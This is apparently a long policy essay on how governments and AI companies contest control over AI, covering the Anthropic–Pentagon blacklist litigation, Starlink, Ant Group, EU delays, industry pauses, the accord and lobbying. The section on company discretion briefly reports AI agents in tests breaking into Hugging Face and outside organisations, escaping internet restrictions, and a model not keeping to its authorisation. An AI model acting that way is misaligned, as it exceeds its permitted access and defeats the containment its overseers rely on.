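American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's contract terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not regard the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

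That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Over three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

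On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

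Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The State Department, the Treasury and other agencies began to drop Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

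### The case each side made

The Pentagon's central argument was about who commands the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Michael also worried about delay. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, but an officer with minutes to respond to an attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. In his memo justifying the designation, he added that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war.

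In November Michael argued that the limits would spread through the department's suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a CNBC interview in which he said that Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for weapons development, and asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers". He described much wider limits than the two in the San Francisco court's account.

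Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. Anthropic's legal complaint was about being punished rather than about losing a customer.

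The charge that Anthropic wanted a veto is strongest if the Pentagon had no good alternative. Hegseth himself said it had many. But he and Trump allowed six months for the change, which suggests the military could not replace Claude immediately.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The narrower one lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for military information systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, could extend the ban to civilian agencies after a review. Nobody had publicly applied either label to an American company before.

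In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that the constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found the motive in the government's own words. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance".

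Lin also held that Anthropic did not fall under the narrower law, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but could not use an empty claim of national security to punish a critic.

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the 2018 law, refused in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

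The appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. He also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions about regulating AI.

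Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of one definition in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting the company. Henderson concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government"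 and said that she saw no evidence of malice.

Henderson's reading fits the list better, since the other items suggest hostile conduct. The majority's reading is also very broad. If a mapping company sold the Pentagon software on the condition that nobody use it to guide missiles, and could enforce that condition, it might count as a supply chain risk even though it disclosed the condition before the sale.

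The courts also assessed the danger differently. In San Francisco the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, or that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model first. One refusal the government cited occurred at a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix it. The remaining danger is that Anthropic might train a future model to refuse some military tasks and that the tests might miss this, which is a real risk but one that exists with every AI supplier.

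On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

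### What the dispute cost each side

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has verified this figure, but there is evidence of some damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

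Investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, more than any company had ever raised in a listing. The Pentagon agreement had been worth at most 200 million dollars, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of that sum. The ban on all dealings with military contractors could have done far more damage than losing the agreement, but Lin had blocked it.

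The Pentagon lost at least some uses of a model that its own secretary admired. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, but Michael said in November that it no longer used Claude for "war activities". Other parts of the government were less hostile. Senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. In September a Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, concluded that the administration did not entirely agree about the company.

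Neither side has given way. The government was able to exclude Anthropic, but it did not get Claude on the terms it wanted and never carried out its threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost any say over what the Pentagon does with other companies' models.

The limits may have survived in a competitor's contracts. OpenAI says its agreements with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If this is accurate, the Pentagon tolerates limits from one supplier that are very similar to those it punished in another. That would support Lin's view that Anthropic's public criticism mattered more than its contract terms. But the contracts may differ in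 who decides whether a use is allowed, and a leaked memo attributed to Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

### Starlink near Crimea

Soon after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, which Musk's company SpaceX runs. That September Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch off coverage near the coast during the attack. Isaacson soon corrected this. Starlink had not been working near Crimea before the attack, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on because he feared the attack would lead to a nuclear war.

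The correction makes Musk's act less dramatic, since he declined to extend a service rather than withdrawing one during a battle. In July 2025 journalists reported that he had ordered a cut to existing coverage during a Ukrainian offensive in the same autumn, which would be more serious, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even in the milder version, a businessman decided whether a US ally could carry out an attack. The operation failed as a result, and Ukraine had no means of putting pressure on him.

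The United States was in a stronger position but had not given SpaceX any order. Musk later said he would have turned the service on if the president had told him to. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink's service in Ukraine. This gave the state back some control, because a government that pays for a service can set terms for it.

### China's action against its platforms

Ant Group, the Chinese payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, planned to raise about 34 billion dollars from a share sale in November 2020. On 24 October Ma gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale ten days later, two days before trading was due to start.

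The authorities had concerns about lending risk as well as wounded pride. Ant arranged a vast number of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so other lenders bore most of the risk. Draft rules published the day before the suspension would have made online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had to reorganise itself under the central bank's supervision, and in 2023 Ma gave up control. That year Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about 79 billion dollars, roughly a quarter of its value before the suspension.

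Alibaba, which Ma had also founded, paid a fine of about $2.8 billion in 2021. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York that June, and within days the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later.

None of these companies openly resisted. China's leaders could make any company obey, but they could not keep investors confident while doing so. Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value. The government later tried to reassure private business, and President Xi Jinping met Ma and other entrepreneurs in February 2025.

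### An export order and a delayed law

In June 2026, while the lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklist continued, the US government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic. The administration ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its most advanced models, Hindustan Times reported, and the order took its model Fable 5 offline. The contrast with February is useful because the government and the company were the same. Anthropic stopped providing a model when the administration wanted it to, but it had refused and gone to court when the Pentagon wanted it to allow more uses.

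The European Union gave way to companies over its AI Act of 2024. The Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, like those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman ruled out a pause, but that November the Commission proposed a delay. The amended law, which took effect in July 2026, moves these duties to December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, got an extra year, until August 2028.

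It is hard to say how much the companies caused the delay. The technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were late, and enforcing the duties without them would have caused confusion. The US government had also criticised European technology rules. Still, the companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months. People who would have gained from the protections, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty system, have to wait that much longer for them.

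### Stopping a firm and making it act

| Conflict | What the firm or industry wanted | The state's instrument | Who gave way | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | To keep two limits on military use | Supply chain risk designation and a federal ban | Neither side by late November | Defence business for Anthropic; Claude for the Pentagon |
| Starlink and Ukraine, 2022 | To keep service off near Crimea | None; Ukraine could only ask | Ukraine | A failed attack |
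| Ant Group and China, from 2020 | To sell shares and keep its lending model | Suspension of the sale, new rules, forced restructuring | Ant | About three quarters of its value; weaker investor confidence |
| Fable 5 and the US, June 2026 | To supply the model to foreigners | Export-control order | Anthropic | The model went offline |
| AI companies and the EU, 2025–26 | A two-year pause in high-risk duties | Legal deadlines | The EU | Later protection for the public |

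The two clear victories for states, over Ant and Fable 5, came when a government told a firm in its own country to stop something. A stock exchange can block a share sale in an afternoon, with little need for the firm's cooperation. The Pentagon and Ukraine wanted a firm to provide something, and neither got it. Lindblom's point that a state can forbid investment but cannot command it therefore also applies to technology.

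This also explains why the possibility of replacement matters. The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic because it had other suppliers of AI. Ukraine had no other satellite service of similar quality, so a quarrel with Musk could have harmed far more than one operation. The EU case fits this explanation less well. The duties require companies to act, but the EU could have fined those that did not comply, and it postponed the duties before testing whether companies would comply.

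Drezner's claim that states can override firms holds only in a narrower form in these cases. A large home state can almost always stop a firm. But if it needs the firm's product or skill, it may not get what it wants unless it is willing to seize the company or compel its staff to work, and even then engineers who object may resign.

### The clashes that never happen

Five famous cases are a poor sample, because a clash becomes open only when both sides think it is worth resisting. Governments sometimes quietly drop reforms for fear of losing investment, and a company that expects to lose its licence if it resists may obey before anyone threatens it. The firm's victory in the first case and the state's in the second both go unrecorded.

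Public clashes between firms and a government are not enough to show how strong the government is, because either side may give way before a dispute becomes public. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there are 100 disagreements. In 50, officials drop their proposal because they fear losing investment. In 40, the firm quietly complies. The other 10 become public, and the government wins 8. Someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that the government wins 80 per cent of the time, although it got its way in only 48 of the 100. If officials had backed down in only 10 cases and firms had quietly complied in 80, the public record would be the same, but the government would have prevailed in 88.

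Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions at the Pentagon's request before their dispute became public. Hegseth also said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. They may have agreed with the Pentagon or decided that an argument was not worth it. Anthropic's concessions are on the public record only because the case went to court, and most contract negotiations never do.

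A government may also start a clash with one firm to influence others. Lin found that the administration wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If nine other suppliers accept all lawful uses because they saw what happened, the government has gained a great deal even if Anthropic never yields. China's treatment of Ant probably had a similar effect. Judging who won would require knowing what other companies stopped saying or asking for afterwards.

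### Home states and host states

Most of the cases in the table involve very large markets, and in three of the five a company clashed with its own government. A home government can act against a firm's headquarters, staff and bank accounts. Anthropic, for example, could not escape an American order by closing an office. A host state, where the firm only sells or provides a service, has less to seize.

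A company is also more likely to give way in a large market than in a small one. Suppose a rule would cost it 30 million dollars a year in each country that adopts it. In a large country where the company earns a profit of 2 billion, it would object but comply. In a small one where it earns 20 million, it would do better to leave, and could credibly threaten to. If the small country's schools and hospitals run on the company's software, the government may drop the rule as soon as someone mentions the risk, without any lawsuit or fine to report.

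The company's home state may also take its side, as the American ambassador did for Starlink in the Gambia, leaving a small country to face both a firm and a great power. The United States and China have won clashes with their own companies, but that is no evidence that the Gambia could win against the same companies. It may even be evidence against it, since a company that obeys its home government becomes a more useful tool for that government abroad.

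### Evidence that would correct the sample

A better study would begin with proposed rules instead of public fights. Researchers could take every rule on AI or banking that a government listed in its work plans over ten years, and record whether it passed, was weakened or disappeared. The US government publishes the rules its agencies are planning, and the European Commission lists the proposals it withdraws. Researchers would then need to find out why each rule changed or disappeared. They could use drafts, officials' diaries, letters from companies and interviews with retired officials, who have less reason to protect a minister. The study would still miss ideas that nobody dared to write down.

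The same method should apply to companies. Product plans that a firm cancelled, or contract terms that it deleted before a meeting with a ministry, would be evidence of the state's quiet power. Firms rarely publish such documents, but lawsuits sometimes force them to.

Sudden changes in dependence would also be informative. If a country that had relied on Starlink gained access to a second satellite network, its government would lose less by offending SpaceX. If the government tightened its rules soon afterwards, and nothing else, such as an election, explained the change, that would suggest dependence had deterred it from acting sooner.

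Researchers could also track the same rule against the same company across many countries. If structural power matters, small markets should drop the rule more often than large ones, even where the company never objects in public. Small countries may also drop rules because they lack the staff to enforce them, so the comparison needs a second rule that is just as hard to enforce but costs the company almost nothing. If small countries adopt that rule and drop only the expensive one, a staff shortage doesn't explain the difference.

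## Who decides how fast and how safely AI is developed

Companies can make most decisions about the pace of AI without anyone's permission, so these decisions never lead to a clash with a government. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) argues that a few private firms make the most important choices about advanced AI: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States can still regulate markets and cut off supplies such as chips. This is broadly right, but "steering" AI involves several decisions made by different people: whether to start training a model, pause, release the result, let outsiders inspect the model, or forbid it.

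### Who holds each decision

| Decision | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | The company | The company, which must notify the European Commission of the largest models | The company, under state supervision |
| Pause | The company | The company | The company, or the authorities by order |
| Release | The company, after a voluntary federal review; export controls can exclude foreigners | The company, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | The company, after a security assessment for many public services |
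| Inspect | Federal testers by agreement; auditors under Illinois law; the Federal Trade Commission by legal demand | The Commission by legal demand | The internet regulator |
| Forbid | Congress and state legislatures; the president in part, through export controls | EU legislators | The government and the Communist Party |

Neither American nor European law requires a licence to train a model. President Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the voluntary review, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The EU's AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission when a model passes a threshold of computing power, but the company can keep training. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, and exempt research that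 the public cannot use. Legal controls in all three places therefore apply mainly at release.

But a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A rule that covered only released models would not have prevented the attack.

The US government has more influence over training in China, through its export controls on chips, although Chesterman notes that such controls depend heavily on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of some advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule but kept controls on advanced chips.

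### How the companies used their discretion in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. It had previously pledged to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic needed no regulator's approval to make this change. If every company adopted the same condition, at most one at a time would have to pause, and in a close race none would. A defender could answer that a careful company that pauses lets a less careful one take the lead.

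OpenAI has paused some of its own development more than once. After the attack on Hugging Face, it imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in another training run got round internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then promised to pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

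These pauses show that a company can slow down despite competition. But OpenAI paused after incidents and test failures that could have led to lawsuits, investigations or lost customers, not because it thought the industry as a whole was moving too fast. It also decided for itself when to restart in August. Similarly, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer after disclosing that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

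Executives then called for a slowdown that would cover everyone. In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Altman agreed to match that commitment and Musk endorsed the essay, but Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

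Two months later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and urged the whole industry to act differently. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should require it to.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Several researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn about problems inside an AI company.

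### Why a company rarely slows down alone

According to Sharma and Monalisa's description of Coxon's account, a company may see the danger of moving too fast and still carry on because it expects its competitors to do so. This can be rational for each company but bad for all of them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that four companies each add one percentage point a year to the chance of an AI disaster. After a disaster, governments would shut the industry down, and every company would lose 100 billion dollars, whoever caused it. A company that pauses alone for six months lowers the chance by half a point, which is worth 0.5 billion dollars to it. But it would lose 3 billion as customers moved to its rivals, so it does not pause. If all four pause, the chance falls by two points, which is worth 2 billion to each. The pause might cost each company only 1 billion in delayed sales, because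 none loses customers to the others, so all four would be better off.

They might still fail to agree. Each company would do best if the other three paused and it did not, so each has a reason to sign an agreement and quietly break it. Someone would have to check that training had stopped. The agreement would also have to cover every serious competitor, including those in China, or customers could switch to companies outside it. Unless the companies use the pause to make their models safer, it mostly postpones the danger.

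American companies also face a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

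Companies can set their own pace, but they need a government's help to slow down together. A government can exempt an agreement from antitrust law, inspect data centres and punish companies that break the agreement. It can also negotiate with the governments of competitors abroad, which no company can do with any authority.

### What governments can require

Outside China, the EU has the most far-reaching binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the company to reduce serious risks. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. It can fine a company that disobeys up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems but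 left these powers in place.

In the United States, most binding rules on AI come from the states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California has had a similar transparency law since January 2026. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October creating a process for validating AI auditors.

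Penalties under the New York and California laws are much smaller than in the EU. New York can fine a company up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of 20 billion dollars, the maximum EU fine would be 600 million, 200 times New York's higher limit. Both state laws deal mainly with disclosure, and neither gives an official the power to stop a training run.

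The federal government has opposed some state rules on AI. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department joined Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, which the state's elected legislature had passed.

Federal oversight of AI safety is mostly voluntary. A federal testing centre, CAISI, examines models before release under agreements with the developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It looks mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The June order added classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which Ropes & Gray (2026) call the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. But a company that refuses to cooperate has reason to fear a binding order, because the administration used export controls that same month to take one of Anthropic's models offline.

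The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is one page long. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire external auditors, and have independent board committees oversee the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and that auditor will probably want to keep the company as a client.

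On 3 December the administration and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and "will aim" to hold the first board committee meetings. The dates make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its word, but the accord still contains no penalty.

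The FTC might be able to enforce a signed promise to hire an auditor, because it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. It is already investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. However, Ferguson is also a vice chair of Trump's task force on AI, so he may be reluctant to turn the president's voluntary accord into a source of legal liability.

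### The powers Congress is considering

Congress has not given any official a general power to pause or forbid advanced AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The November elections improved the bills' prospects by giving the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027.

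The most important proposal to give the government power to pause AI development is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or even internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Because it covers internal use, it could apply to a case like the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further by banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new safety agency exists.

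None of this is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state standards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Democrat is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that the act's Republican author has not accepted the changes.

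The Democrats will also have only 56 votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts that state laws will continue to set the standard companies have to meet.

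### Capture in AI policy

Binding federal rules may be missing partly because companies have captured the process. Before most of these events, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the risk of such capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

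Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which industry influences the researchers whom officials consult. Nine mentioned companies' control over information, seven named companies' status among officials, and seven named their influence over the media. The study shows which channels experts had noticed but doesn't measure how well each one works, so later events are a useful check.

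Lobbying had one clear success in December 2025, when, after months of pressure from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although Lau and colleagues add that none had been shipped. Nvidia had helped to loosen Washington's main control over how fast its Chinese rivals can train models. This does not prove capture, since an official might honestly believe that selling chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers. The policy may not last, because the leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

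#### Election money

The industry gained much less from spending on the 2026 elections. Two networks of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) took opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

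Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates who were likely to win anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent 4.8 million dollars on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state easily.

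The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million to Leading the Future.

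The Bloomberg columnist Mukunda thinks such spending can work even when it does not change a result, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. The first signs since the election suggest otherwise. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the biggest beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, called for federal guardrails. Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, backed state AI rules after the network spent more than $2 million on him.

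The industry does not need a majority to keep things as they are, because a bill has to get past the House, the Senate and the president, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages. NDTV Profit notes that access to a few lawmakers can be enough to block a bill or extract concessions. The best test of the industry's political spending will be what happens to the FRONTIER Act and similar bills in committee, where voters pay little attention.

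The fight between the two networks also obscured the fact that both promote AI and neither wants development to stop. Supporters of a halt have much less money. In December a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign for a halt, AP reported. That is less than a tenth of what the two networks spent together. The networks' spending gave voters a choice between lighter and stricter rules for building advanced AI, but no group with comparable money raised the question of whether to build it at all. This is the kind of agenda-setting that most of Wei's experts had described.

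#### Expertise

Officials also depend on companies to tell them what the technology can do. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays about the future of AI that Altman and Amodei published in 2024. Although the two lead competing companies, both presented AGI as inevitable, admitted some risks within an optimistic story, and implied that companies like theirs were indispensable. Barkett argues that such essays help create the companies' authority, and cites earlier work on how firms won self-regulation partly by presenting themselves as the only actors who know enough to govern AI. This is evidence that companies try to gain power by shaping how people discuss AI, but two essays cannot show whether officials were persuaded.

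The testing arrangements are better evidence of dependence. CAISI tests models before release because developers agree to it, and the companies hire the auditors under the accord. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, because their behavior is harder to understand.

However, a government has less need to take a company's word in fields where it already has its own specialists. At the December meeting, the White House repeated the government's own assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. The NSA has employed cryptographers for decades and can check such a claim. Hiring AI specialists would be expensive, but probably cheaper than most remedies for corporate power, and it would help whichever party was in office.

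### When companies ask for rules

AI companies have sometimes asked governments to regulate them. Anthropic endorsed California's transparency law before it passed in 2025, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026. If companies had completely captured their regulators, they would be unlikely to support rules that cost them money.

Another explanation is Ferguson's worry about a moat, that a large company may welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Whether this explanation fits depends on whom the rule burdens. The strictest duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. They impose costs on Anthropic but not on most start-ups, so they do little to protect large companies from small competitors.

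A company's general call for national regulation is weaker evidence that it is willing to be regulated than its support for a particular bill whose text and penalties are already known. The company may want a mild federal law to replace stricter state ones, and Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. OpenAI's position will be easier to judge once Congress votes on whether federal law should override New York's.

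### When governments run the dangerous programme

Moving these decisions from companies to governments would not necessarily make AI development safer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research on medicines and vaccines.

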